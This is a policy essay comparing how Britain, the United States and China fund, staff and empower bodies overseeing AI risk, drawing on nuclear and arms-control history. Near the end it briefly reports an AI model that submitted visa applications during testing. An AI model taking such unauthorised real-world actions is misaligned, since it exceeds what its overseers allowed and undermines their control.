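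The Strategic Defence Review of June 2025, by contrast, emphasises AI as a way to make a small force more lethal. It calls for a "digital targeting web" by 2027 that would connect sensors to weapons so that forces can strike faster. The National Security Strategy, published the same month, treats AI largely as a technology in which Britain must compete. Both came out more than a year before Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact", so they cannot show whether he has learned anything. A new strategy that slowed the targeting web until testers could vouch for it would be better evidence of learning than his speech.

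| Document | Danger in view | What the danger changes |
|---|---|---|
| US autonomous weapons directive, 2012, revised 2023 | Weapons that attack the wrong target | A procedure, though officials can waive it |
| US AI Action Plan, 2025 | Unpredictable models and biological misuse | Some procedures, while winning the race stays the goal |
| Pentagon AI strategy, January 2026 | Imperfect alignment | Nothing, because speed ranks above it |
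| US presidential memorandum, June 2026 | Unreliable AI, and companies that could switch it off | Procedures for testing and yearly review |
| Chinese safety framework, 2024, revised 2025 | Misuse and loss of control | Recommended procedures for civilians |
| Chinese papers on military AI | Unreliable AI and escalation | Mostly the preface |
| British directive on dependable AI, 2024 | Unreliable AI | A procedure |
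| British defence and security strategies, 2025 | Mainly rivals with better AI | Little |

None of these documents ranks control above military advantage, as complex learning about AI risk would probably require.

### Who decides to launch

Meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed for the first time that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They gave up little by agreeing, since neither leader wanted to hand that decision to a machine. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review had already adopted the same principle, and Britain had promised that year to keep human political control of its own nuclear weapons. The statement is therefore weak evidence that either leader had changed his mind, but it shows that the two governments could agree on one limit.

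Later American revisions have left the principle less secure on paper. Guidance attached to Biden's national security memorandum required a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, but Trump rescinded it in June 2026. The public text of the replacement doesn't mention nuclear weapons, although it provides for a classified annex. Congress endorsed human control in the defence act for 2025, and the Senate committee's draft would go further and prohibit AI from making any launch decision.

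A promise about the final decision also leaves out most of the steps that lead to it. The Senate draft would not bar AI from choosing nuclear targets, though a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would. According to the Pentagon, China is building the radars and satellites it would need to fire back before incoming missiles land. A leader would then have only minutes to decide, and if software has already identified the attack and selected the response, he may do little more than approve it. An American observer trying to judge how much human control remains would need to know how long Chinese exercises give the leader to decide, and whether he ever practises refusing approval.

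## Budgets and staff

Budgets are usually better evidence of what a government believes than speeches are, but they can mislead badly. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans making and keeping germ weapons. It then expanded a secret programme to make them, and its published budgets showed no sign of the programme.

The government hid much of the work inside a civilian organisation called Biopreparat, which appeared to make vaccines and medicines. The National Interest's *In 1979, the Soviet Union Covered Up a Bio 'Chernobyl'* reports that the programme was under way within a year of the signing and employed 50,000 people at 52 sites. Even Biopreparat's managers were not cleared to know why leaders had ordered it.

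In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth, but they needed insiders to confirm the size of the Soviet biological weapons programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's four main research institutes, defected in October 1989, and the organisation's deputy director, Ken Alibek, defected in autumn 1992, according to CISSM (2019), a security studies centre at the University of Maryland.

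By the time Alibek left, Russia had admitted the programme. On 29 January 1992 President Boris Yeltsin recommitted Russia to the convention and told Western leaders what the Soviet Union had done, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). Yeltsin, who had been the party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979, also told President George H. W. Bush that American suspicions about Sverdlovsk were correct. In April he ordered an end to the work, but historians quoted in the encyclopedia article *Soviet biological weapons program* say that officials did not obey him. NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* reports that the Russian government now denies having any such programme.

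An analyst who trusted Soviet budgets would have mistaken weapons work for medical research. A suspicious analyst might make the opposite mistake today, because Russia still has laboratories that could make either vaccines or weapons. Outsiders can also overestimate what a secret programme achieved. FAS describes missile warheads with cooling systems and more than a hundred germ bomblets each, but a later 900-page history, quoted in FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, found that nobody ever completed or tested such a system for the SS-18 missile. The history also could not establish why the Soviet Union wanted germ weapons or against whom it meant to use them, so even a good count of people and sites did not reveal what Soviet leaders believed.

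AI budgets can be misread in the same ways. An engineer who tests whether a model can break into a bank needs much the same skills as one who is trying to make it do so, and a payroll does not show which of them a government has hired. A government may also test models under a secret intelligence budget, in which case its visible safety budget would understate its spending.

### Why money is harder to fake

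Spending on AI safety is better evidence of a government's concern than ministers' promises, which can be repeated without giving anything up. To fund safety work, the finance ministry has to turn down another department, and auditors can check later where the money went. Budgets are also set every year, so a government that doesn't care about the danger has regular chances to stop paying.

However, AI safety budgets are small. Britain gave its AI Security Institute £66 million in 2025/26, about 0.005 per cent of public spending, or roughly £1 per person. Judging by Quek's findings, that is probably too little to impress a rival.

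Safety's share of a government's AI spending is more informative than the total, because a government that is excited about AI may spend more on everything connected with it. A trend over several years is more informative than a single large announcement, which may only be a response to a scandal. Cuts are a better test than growth, because when money is plentiful a safety office may survive only because nobody needs to close it. If a finance minister cuts everything around the office but spares it, somebody probably defended it.

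Skilled staff are perhaps the hardest to fake. People who can find flaws in the newest models could earn several times as much at the companies that build them, and few would stay in an office that existed for show. They also need access to those models and enough computing power to test them. In July 2026 the British institute warned that low-budget tests may understate what a model can do in a cyberattack, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A government that saves money on testing may therefore conclude that a dangerous model is harmless.

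### Britain

The British science ministry, DSIT, planned to give the AI Security Institute £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, or £240 million in all. This was slightly less than the £66 million of 2025/26, and because the annual amount was fixed, inflation would have reduced what the institute could buy each year. In October 2026 the new chancellor, John Healey, added £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). If the institute receives it over the three years from April 2027, its budget will rise to £100 million a year.

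The AI Security Institute is well staffed. It reports having more than 100 technical employees and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of computing. Several of its leaders came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A minister quoted in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* said that developers give the institute early access to their models. It has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, according to DSIT's annual report.

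Healey announced the extra money five weeks before Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that humans must remain in control of AI. The speech is a little more credible because the government had already committed money. But Burnham and Healey were both new to their jobs, so the increase could reflect a change of ministers as easily as learning.

Britain spends much more on making AI useful. The institute's £240 million was part of £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's plan to develop and spread AI, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The same plan pays for a twentyfold expansion of public computing for AI research and gives up to £500 million to a unit that backs British AI companies. UKRI, Britain's public research funder, has a separate four-year AI strategy worth £1.6 billion, described in DSIT's *UK backs new AI labs to make technology cheaper*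 (2026). The government has also pledged up to £750 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, and more than £1 billion for the armed forces' digital targeting web.

### The United States

The recently renamed US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). For the 2026 fiscal year, Congress told NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement but only "up to" $10 million on the centre, so NIST could have given it less (Federal Budget IQ, *FY26 appropriations tech funding in Commerce Justice and Science bill*). The $10 million is about an eighth of the British institute's yearly budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

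The Washington think tank IFP puts the centre's funding nearer $15 million, because it counts a loan from a government technology fund. It estimates that the centre needs $84 million a year to do everything the administration assigns it in the AI Action Plan. IFP also calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's spending as a share of the national budget. That looks too high, because British public spending is about £1.3 trillion a year and US federal spending about $7 trillion. The same share would be roughly $350 million, which is still 35 times what Congress provided.

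The Trump administration asked Congress to give the centre $27 million for the 2027 fiscal year and to cut NIST's total budget from $1.85 billion to $854 million, according to NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*. Most of that cut would come from ending one-off projects that members of Congress had added. Excluding those projects, NIST's budget would fall by about 28 per cent, by the figures in *NIST Budget Update*, which Gates and Szakal (2026) presented to the agency's advisers. AI was still the only programme due to grow, and quantum computing and biotechnology would each lose about a third of their money.

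This is good evidence that the administration values the centre, but weaker evidence that it fears AI, because a president who cared only about beating China could have requested most of the increase. NIST justified the increase as a way to strengthen America's "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". It would spend $11 million of the new money on rapid tests of American and foreign models, including tests for national security threats. The other $5 million would pay for research, published evaluations and the promotion of AI that "protects free speech and American values".

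The centre has not received the increase. FedScoop reported that in January 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources". In June a House committee advanced a bill to write the centre into law and authorise funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), but Congress still has to provide the money in a later law. By late November Congress had not settled the 2027 budget, and the government was running on a stopgap that expires on 11 December, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. Stopgaps usually keep agencies' funding at about the previous year's level.

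The American centre does badly on staff. NIST had lost about 420 employees by May 2025 through buyouts and the departure of probationary workers. In April 2026 the government hired a director for the centre and fired him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. The centre has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research. The budget request would add 34 posts, but most of the scientists would earn between $144,000 and $169,000 a year, far less than leading AI companies pay. NIST set the centre a target of eight published evaluations in 2027 if Congress approved the increase and four if it did not.

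The US government puts far more money into AI capability. In July 2026 it pledged $5 billion for AI in government-backed science (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*), even though overall federal research funding was due to fall. The Pentagon's 2026 budget request included about $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, although much of that was for drones and other vehicles rather than AI.

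### China

There is no reliable public figure for China's spending on AI safety or for how many people its state bodies employ on it. The work is spread across standards committees, ministry research institutes, universities and state-backed laboratories. Several of these belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association, which acts as the country's counterpart to the British and American institutes but publishes no comparable budget.

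The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, which would complicate any estimate. An "AI *anquan*" budget might pay for research on loss of control, protection against hackers or censorship of chatbots. A total that mixed these would be a poor measure of spending on AI risk.

Some Chinese spending on AI capability is public, such as the national AI fund of about 60 billion yuan (roughly $8 billion) that state investors set up in January 2025. But local governments and state-owned companies also pay for data centres, and nobody has a complete account of what they spend. The official defence budget does not list AI separately. Calculating the share of China's AI spending that goes to safety would therefore require guessing both the safety spending and the total.

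| | United Kingdom | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main safety institute | £60m a year planned, plus £120m announced in October 2026 | Up to $10m in 2026; $27m requested for 2027 | No reliable figure |
| Its staff | More than 100 technical employees | No permanent head; 34 new posts requested | No reliable figure |
| Civilian AI and computing | £2bn action plan (including the institute's £240m), £1.6bn research strategy, up to £750m supercomputer | $5bn pledged for AI in science | 60bn yuan fund, among others |
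| Military AI | More than £1bn for the targeting web | About $13.4bn requested for autonomous systems in 2026 | No reliable figure |

### Calculating a safety share

Britain publishes enough data to calculate a rough safety share. The simplest calculation divides the institute's original £240 million by the £2 billion for the action plan, which gives 12 per cent. Both figures come from the same spending review, and the £2 billion includes the £240 million.

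The October 2026 package changes both numbers. The items the Treasury listed add up to £621 million, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). If all of it falls within the same four years, the institute's share is £360 million out of £2,621 million, or about 14 per cent. Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*, puts the package at more than £700 million, which would lower that share by less than a percentage point.

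A wider definition of AI spending lowers the institute's share further, to 7 per cent. It adds UKRI's £1.6 billion and the supercomputer's £750 million, bringing the total to £4,971 million. This total probably counts some money twice because, according to a government statement published by UKPOL, UKRI's figure includes work it does for DSIT. Scientists will also use the supercomputer for much besides AI.

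The Treasury put £415 million under the heading "AI Security". This includes the institute's £120 million, £165 million for defence against biological threats and £130 million for two cybersecurity programmes. A wider definition of safety that counts all of this would raise the total to £655 million, or 25 per cent of the plan and package together.

| Counted as safety | Counted as AI spending | Share |
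|---|---|---|
| Institute's original budget, £240m | Action plan, £2,000m | 12% |
| Institute with the October money, £360m | Action plan and October package, £2,621m | 14% |
| Institute with the October money, £360m | The same, plus UKRI's strategy and the supercomputer, £4,971m | 7% |
| Institute's original budget and everything under "AI Security", £655m | Action plan and October package, £2,621m | 25% |

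The 14 per cent figure is the most useful for judging whether Britain has learned about AI risk, because the institute's main job is to study and test dangerous models. It is slightly too low, since some of the biological and cyber money also pays for protection against misuse of AI. But a government would want to detect epidemics and repair weak computer systems even if it were not worried about AI.

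The American share is much smaller under a similar definition. If the government spreads its $5 billion for AI in science over five years, CAISI's $10 million is about 1 per cent of each year's total. The share rises to about 5 per cent if all of NIST's AI work counts as safety. Both figures fall below half a per cent if the total includes the Pentagon's autonomous systems. These estimates leave out safety research at other agencies, such as the military research agency DARPA, so the true share is probably somewhat higher.

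Britain's government spends less on AI capability, so a modest institute makes up more of its total. Its higher share therefore doesn't prove that it takes the danger more seriously. Neither country's share includes what private companies spend.

### What budgets leave out

Budgets often change long after beliefs do. American agencies start preparing their requests more than a year before the money arrives. The administration wrote its $27 million request before the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, two models that IFP describes as a large advance in the ability to carry out cyberattacks, so the request cannot show whether they changed anyone's mind. The first budget that officials prepared after seeing them would be better evidence. Britain's freeze until 2030 is also poor evidence of what ministers believed in early 2026, because the government had set those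 figures in June 2025.

A government can also act on a new belief without spending much. If a law required companies to pay outside experts to test every new model, the companies would bear most of the cost and the safety share would hardly change. Budgets are therefore better evidence about governments that do the testing themselves, as Britain does, than about those that make companies pay for it.

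Officials can also move old work under a new heading. Public health officials were watching for epidemics long before AI became a concern, and some of the £65 million in Britain's package for biological surveillance and medical countermeasures might have gone to that work anyway. An observer could check whether total biosecurity spending rose or only the part labelled AI. Comparisons will be harder now that ministers have moved the AI Security Institute from DSIT to the prime minister's office, as Computer Weekly reported, because its money will appear in a different set of accounts.

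Companies already pay for some of Britain's public safety work. OpenAI gave £5.6 million to the institute's fund for alignment research, the Alignment Project, which has raised over £27 million, according to *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI and Anthropic have also promised the new AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models, while the government is putting in £100 million. The credits probably cost the companies less than their face value. They will leave the lab dependent on two of the companies whose models might help somebody make a biological weapon.

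## Institutions and the power to stop a release

A government can hire excellent people to test AI models and still give nobody the authority to keep a dangerous one off the market. A testing agency without that authority is weak evidence that the government has learned about the danger. Ministers are more reluctant to grant the authority than to hire testers, because the agency may one day use it against a company they want to succeed.

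### Offices for show

In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many offices and procedures that barely affect their work because they need to look respectable to the outsiders who supply their money and recruits. Enforcing all of these structures would disrupt the work, so managers keep them and let people carry on as before. Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling. They added that decoupled organisations avoid looking closely at results. Schools, for example, tend to count their students rather than find out how much they have learned.

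An office can be decoupled without anyone lying, and its staff may work hard and believe in their task. In 2012 Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell described a related problem, in which an organisation faithfully carries out a policy that does little to achieve its purpose. For example, an AI institute might test every new model thoroughly while companies still release every model on the day they had planned.

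Organizations sometimes begin to use structures they first adopted for show. András Tilcsik (2010) studied a government agency in a post-Communist country that adopted a formal budgeting method under outside pressure but went on allocating money informally. To keep up appearances, it had to hire people who knew the method, and they believed in it. As they gained influence, the agency began to use the method.

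To find out whether an AI body is decoupled, an observer can ask who gets information about a danger and who can delay or forbid a release. The observer can also ask who loses something by ignoring a warning, and what would survive a change of government.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

An agency can have both the information and the legal power to stop a project and still approve it. In 1954 Congress gave the US Atomic Energy Commission two jobs, promoting civilian nuclear power and protecting the public from it. Two years later a group of companies led by Detroit Edison asked to build an experimental reactor, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, about thirty miles from Detroit. The commission's safety advisers wrote that nobody yet knew enough to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. The commission withheld their letter and granted a construction permit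 in August 1956. The warning became public because one commissioner, Thomas Murray, mentioned it to Congress.

The commission argued that it could approve construction first and settle the safety questions later, before it let the reactor run. The Supreme Court accepted this argument in 1961. Justice William Douglas dissented because he thought that once a company had spent millions, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant". In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the reactor's coolant and some of the fuel melted, though the accident injured nobody.

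The commission had received the warning and could have refused the permit. But its members had more to lose by delaying a programme that Congress and the industry wanted than by approving a reactor that might fail ten years later. In the early 1970s some of the commission's researchers testified that they doubted the emergency cooling systems of the reactors it was licensing. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission and gave licensing to a separate body, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

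Critics described the Atomic Energy Commission as captured, meaning that it served the industry it was supposed to regulate. This fairly describes many of its decisions, although the commission had done so much to create the industry that it hardly needed outside pressure to favor it. The historians George Mazuzan and Samuel Walker also found that many of its regulatory staff took safety seriously.

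After the Fermi dispute, Congress made the safety advisers a permanent committee in 1957 and required that their reports on reactors be published. The committee outlived the Atomic Energy Commission and went on to advise the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. This looks like organisational learning, but by Congress rather than the Atomic Energy Commission.

### How China acquired arms control experts

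In the 1960s Chinese leaders denounced arms control as a way for the superpowers to protect their monopoly. By the end of 1996 China had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and signed treaties banning chemical weapons and nuclear tests. The political scientists Michael Swaine and Alastair Iain Johnston estimated that China had signed 10 to 20 per cent of the arms control agreements open to it in 1970, and 85 to 90 per cent by 1996.

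The Chinese government also acquired disarmament experts. *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes* (Medeiros, 2002) traced their rise through interviews and Chinese publications. China joined the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva, in 1980 and needed people who could follow the talks. In 1982 the Foreign Ministry opened a disarmament division with five officials. Army officers, weapons scientists and academics later took up the subject, and by the early 2000s hundreds of people worked on it. In 1997, while the rest of the government was shrinking, the ministry replaced a division of 15 diplomats with a department of about 40.

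In *Learning versus Adaptation* (1996), Johnston asked whether all this showed that Chinese policymakers had learned. They would have learned if their basic beliefs about security had changed, for instance, if they now thought China was safer when its rivals also felt safe. If their goals were the same as before and staying outside the treaties had simply become more damaging, they would only have adapted. Either could explain the new experts and treaty signatures, so Johnston also looked at what Chinese strategists believed and what China gave up under the agreements.

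Johnston found some signs of learning. The experts were a real community, and some of them had absorbed foreign ideas about how an arms race can make both sides less secure. He was also the first to describe the meetings at which the Foreign Ministry asked specialists from across the government to discuss new proposals. But most of the agreements required little of China. Treaties that keep nuclear weapons out of Antarctica or off the seabed, for example, did not limit any force it was planning. Chinese strategists still thought mainly about relative power, and some wanted a larger arsenal that could fight a limited nuclear war. Johnston concluded that adaptation explained Chinese policy better than learning did.

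In *Prospects for Chinese Nuclear Force Modernization*, another article from that period, Johnston estimated that China already had the technical capacity to make its nuclear forces two to three times larger. Whether it would depended on its doctrine, resources and commitment to arms control, and on US actions. If Chinese leaders had only adapted, arms control was unlikely to restrain them for long once the other conditions changed.

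Medeiros describes expertise that served old goals. After the United States imposed sanctions over Chinese missile sales in 1991, Chinese aerospace exporters formed a network to study foreign arms markets and the international rules on missile exports. They published a journal on the subject, but Medeiros concludes that much of the work was meant to find out how much they could still sell. An outsider counting Chinese specialists in missile controls would have included these people.

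Medeiros calls the community's growth "largely a reactive process", a response to foreign negotiations, treaty obligations and American policy. But he also finds that the experts improved Chinese research and had a real influence on policy. In the agency Tilcsik studied, too, people hired because of outside pressure changed how the organisation worked.

### The nuclear test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty is the hardest case for Johnston's verdict, because China gave something up by accepting it. Gill and Medeiros, in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China’s Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*, describe it as the first time China agreed in a multilateral treaty to verifiable caps on its own weapons. Chinese weapons scientists had deep reservations, because the ban would make it harder to develop new warheads. China had carried out 45 tests, compared with more than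 a thousand by the United States. Eric Arnett, writing for the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, called China's acceptance a watershed in its arms control policy.

China was under strong foreign pressure to stop testing nuclear weapons. The other four declared nuclear powers had observed an informal moratorium, which France broke in September 1995. France stopped testing again in January 1996, which left China as the only country still testing while negotiators finished the test ban treaty. Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan complained about tests near their borders, and protesters gathered at Chinese embassies in their capitals. Japan suspended grant aid after a Chinese test in May 1995.

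The Japanese money cannot explain much by itself, because China tested again that August and twice more in 1996. Japan also did not cut its loans, which were worth far more than the grants. China stopped only after it had finished the tests it most wanted, announcing a moratorium on the day of the last one, 29 July 1996. China was the second country to sign the treaty, after the United States, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs. NTI's *Nuclear Testing* notes that neither country had ratified it by 2024.

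Johnston returned to the case in *Social States* to examine why states sometimes cooperate against their material interests. He distinguished three ways international institutions can change a government's behaviour. In mimicking, officials copy what others do because they are new and unsure how to behave. In persuasion, they change their minds. In social influence, they go along with a group to win approval or avoid disgrace, whatever they privately think. Johnston explained China's signing of the test ban mainly by social influence. Chinese diplomats had called for disarmament for decades, and China would have looked hypocritical if it had blocked a treaty that most developing countries wanted.

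On this account, China made a real sacrifice without coming to believe anything new about nuclear weapons, so signing the treaty counts as tactical adaptation. A government can therefore sacrifice a lot for its reputation alone. Gill and Medeiros allow for mixed motives, because some Chinese officials also expected the treaty to bring long-term security gains.

Taking part in the talks did change some beliefs, which is a case of simple learning. Pan Zhenqiang, a military scholar in Beijing, wrote in 1996 that some treaties contained terms unfavourable to China because China had been absent when others wrote them. He wanted China to take a more active part in future.

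### What China learned from signing

Almost thirty years later, the Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang argued that Beijing's core beliefs about arms control still needed to change. *Keeping Pace with the Times* (Wu, 2025) describes a Chinese tradition of protecting military modernisation, putting building weapons ahead of reassuring rivals, and keeping a high level of secrecy. China's stockpile grew from about 260 warheads in 2015 to 600 in 2025, roughly the increase Johnston had thought possible.

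The test ban helped to form this tradition. According to *Why Isn't China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?* (Wu, 2025), Chinese officials concluded that the superpowers test as much as they need and then write treaties to stop everybody else. They saw this in 1963, when China was about to build its first bomb, and again in 1996. By Levy's definition this is learning too, though the lesson is different from the one Western negotiators hoped they would draw.

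Wu thinks Chinese officials could still learn to see arms control as a shared interest, partly by studying the Cold War and the war in Ukraine. His earlier *Arms Control and Global Strategic Stability in Great Power Competition* similarly urges Beijing to draw on the experience of US–Soviet talks. He also values unofficial meetings between Chinese and American experts, which have trained young Chinese scholars since the 1980s. The Pentagon stopped supporting one series of these meetings in 2019 because official talks were making no progress. By Wu's reasoning, that was a mistake, because unofficial meetings are one way to prepare officials for official talks.

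Wu doubts that Chinese strategists will accept the idea of a shared interest until they believe their forces could survive an American first strike. If he is right, learning depends partly on the balance of power, and even a specialist in Beijing would find it hard to separate the two.

In November 2025 China published its first white paper on arms control in twenty years. Much of it restates old positions, such as support for the test ban and opposition to cuts in China's own arsenal, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Should We Read China’s First White Paper on Arms Control*. The Jamestown Foundation's *The PRC’s Expanding Arms Control Agenda* points to a new chapter on emerging fields, including AI. If the officials behind that chapter hold the belief Wu describes, they may see an American proposal to limit the training of AI models as another test ban, because the United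 States has already trained the best ones.

### China's AI bodies

The China AI Safety and Development Association began much as the arms control community did. Britain and the United States had set up AI safety institutes and were building an international network of them, and China had no obvious counterpart. In February 2025, several Chinese universities, laboratories and state research institutes introduced the association at an AI summit in Paris. It represents China in discussions abroad but has no authority over Chinese companies.

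The association is weak evidence of learning, because a government that only wanted a part in AI talks would have set it up too. It may still matter later because its members study dangerous models, and officials looking for advice after an accident would probably turn to them, much as Gorbachev turned to specialists who had been writing for years.

The Chinese state gave the power to stop a release to a different body, the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and file with the regulator to offer the public a chatbot capable of influencing opinion. Baidu showed its chatbot Ernie in March 2023 but opened it to everyone only at the end of August, after the regulator approved it. By the end of 2024, the regulator had registered 302 such services.

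However, the regulator was mostly looking for dangers other than AI risk. A 2024 technical standard lists 31 dangers. The list begins with content that violates "core socialist values" and also covers discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of personal rights. None of them involves an AI system escaping human control. The rules also exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public, although a model could cause serious harm inside the company that built it.

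The filing rules show that the party fears what chatbots might say, as it did with newspapers and social media, so they apply an old policy to a new technology. But Beijing could extend this working procedure to loss of control within months by adding tests to the standard. That would be much better evidence of learning than another speech by Xi, because companies would have to delay models that failed.

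An amendment to China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, added AI to the law for the first time. Under one article, the state is to support AI research and computing power and to improve risk monitoring and safety supervision. The article sets no test that a model must pass. A law is harder to abandon than a policy slogan, but this one obliges officials both to promote AI and to supervise it, as Congress obliged the Atomic Energy Commission to do with nuclear power in 1954.

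### Britain's institute without a law

Britain's AI Safety Institute, founded by Rishi Sunak's government in November 2023, has survived under three prime ministers and through a change of governing party. In February 2025 Labour's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Three days earlier the US vice president, JD Vance, had told the Paris summit that worrying about safety would not win the future of AI. The timing suggests Britain was adjusting its language to suit Washington. The institute kept studying dangerous abilities and loss of control, so its work changed less than the new name implies.

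The institute gets good information because developers let it test models early. It has no legal right to this access and cannot delay a release. If it found that a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, it could warn the company and ministers. The company would probably listen, but if it did not, ministers would have no law written for stopping the release.

On 30 November 2026, Andy Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. It might shorten the time between a warning and a decision. Cabinet committees can settle disputes between ministries, and a dangerous model would cause such a dispute because the business department would want it on sale. But a prime minister can abolish a Cabinet committee at will, and this one is too new to have decided anything important.

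Labour promised in 2024 to put binding requirements on the companies that develop the most powerful models, but then repeatedly postponed the bill. A parliamentary committee asked for a bill in September 2026. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham had indicated that international principles should come first.

A prime minister who had learned about the danger might still wait to legislate. Most of the companies are American, and if Britain acted alone they could release their models elsewhere or stop cooperating with the institute. That is a weaker reason to delay a short bill that only made the institute's access a legal right. Companies already grant that access, so the bill would change little for them, and Burnham has the power to propose it. His decision to wait is therefore some evidence that he had not learned deeply about the danger, but it is weak evidence because he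 had been in office for only a few months.

Burnham made the institute's warning harder to ignore by reading from its letter in front of MPs. The Atomic Energy Commission, by contrast, had withheld its advisers' letter about the Fermi reactor. If an AI system causes a disaster that the institute warned of, Burnham's opponents will have public evidence that he had been told. A politician who only wanted a theme for the G20 could have made the speech without reading from the letter.

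### Washington's improvised powers

In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report the results of safety tests on their largest AI models. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. The AI Safety Institute, founded under Biden, survived, but in June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to resist burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. It continued to test models for their ability to help with cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. The change of administration explains the new name, but the continued testing suggests that some concern about misuse outlasted the officials who first acted on it.

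In June 2026 Trump ordered a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order says it creates no licensing requirement. A month before release, a company has already spent heavily on training and has probably told its customers when to expect the model, so it has the momentum that Justice Douglas described.

But that same month the government showed that it could stop a model by other means. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A Lawfare analysis from October 2026 calls the result a licensing system in practice.

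Taking an American company's best models off the market for 19 days is surprising for an administration that opposes regulation and wants to stay ahead of China. A government that saw no danger in AI would have been unlikely to do it. However, export controls exist to keep technology away from foreigners, so the administration may have been worried that China would get the models. Anthropic had also quarrelled with the Pentagon in February, which may have been a motive. Anthropic's customers and shareholders bore most of the cost of the withdrawal, so the White House sacrificed little. The request to OpenAI is useful evidence because a quarrel with Anthropic cannot explain it.

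Whether the withdrawal counts as learning depends on what happened during those 19 days. If government testers found a dangerous ability and let the models return once Anthropic had fixed it, officials were probably acting on new information about AI risk. If Anthropic only agreed to terms it had previously resisted, officials were bargaining. Outsiders may not find out soon, because The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework. Without published criteria, the next administration would inherit the legal power without a routine for using it.

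In September Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed an accord on superintelligence, which Trump called "morally binding". Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, according to coverage linked in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). A moral obligation carries no penalty, so a company could sign to improve its image and a president could sign to avoid making law. The accord would be stronger evidence of learning if a company delayed a profitable model because of it.

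### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump's AI task force includes people who could act on a warning. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and the head of the Federal Trade Commission helps to lead it. Its other members include the vice president, the defence and Treasury secretaries, and David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). The task force is supposed to consult consumers, religious organisations and public interest groups as well as AI companies (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026).

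The force adopted its charter on 15 October, at its first official meeting, according to Semafor's *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026). That gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. Its first decision was to ask the president's science advisers for a report on three kinds of risk: attacks on computer systems and infrastructure, biological and other dangerous uses, and "model control and accountability". These closely match AI risk as defined here and do not include competition with China. The charter's agenda is therefore better evidence of concern about AI itself than the name "Super Intelligence Force" was.

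The members were also responding to an incident. Stan reports that their first case was an Anthropic model that had submitted visa applications during testing. They told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, is to build a system for companies to report hacks, breaches and other problems early. If a government realizes after an accident that it hears about accidents too late, and then sets up a better way to hear about them, it has done some simple learning.

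But the people at the meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules, and the force's leaders did not say what would happen to a company that reported late. Michael's own department treats testing as an obstacle to speed. He could use the reports to argue for delaying a model that the Pentagon wants, but his colleagues would have reason to discourage him.

| Body or rule | Gets information | Can stop a release | Who loses by ignoring a warning | Would survive new leaders |
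|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's safety association | From its members' research | No | Nobody | Probably, while it is useful abroad |
| China's filing rules | Yes, about public services | Yes | Companies, and officials if a chatbot embarrasses the party | Yes |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | Yes, if companies agree | No | Burnham, who made its warning public | It already has |
| Britain's Cabinet committee | From the institute and ministries | Not without a new law | Its members, if voters find out | Only if the next prime minister wants it |
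| US testing centre and voluntary access | Yes, if companies agree | No | Nobody | The centre has, under a new name |
| US export controls | Only through other agencies | Yes, as in June 2026 | Mainly the company | The law would, but perhaps not this use of it |
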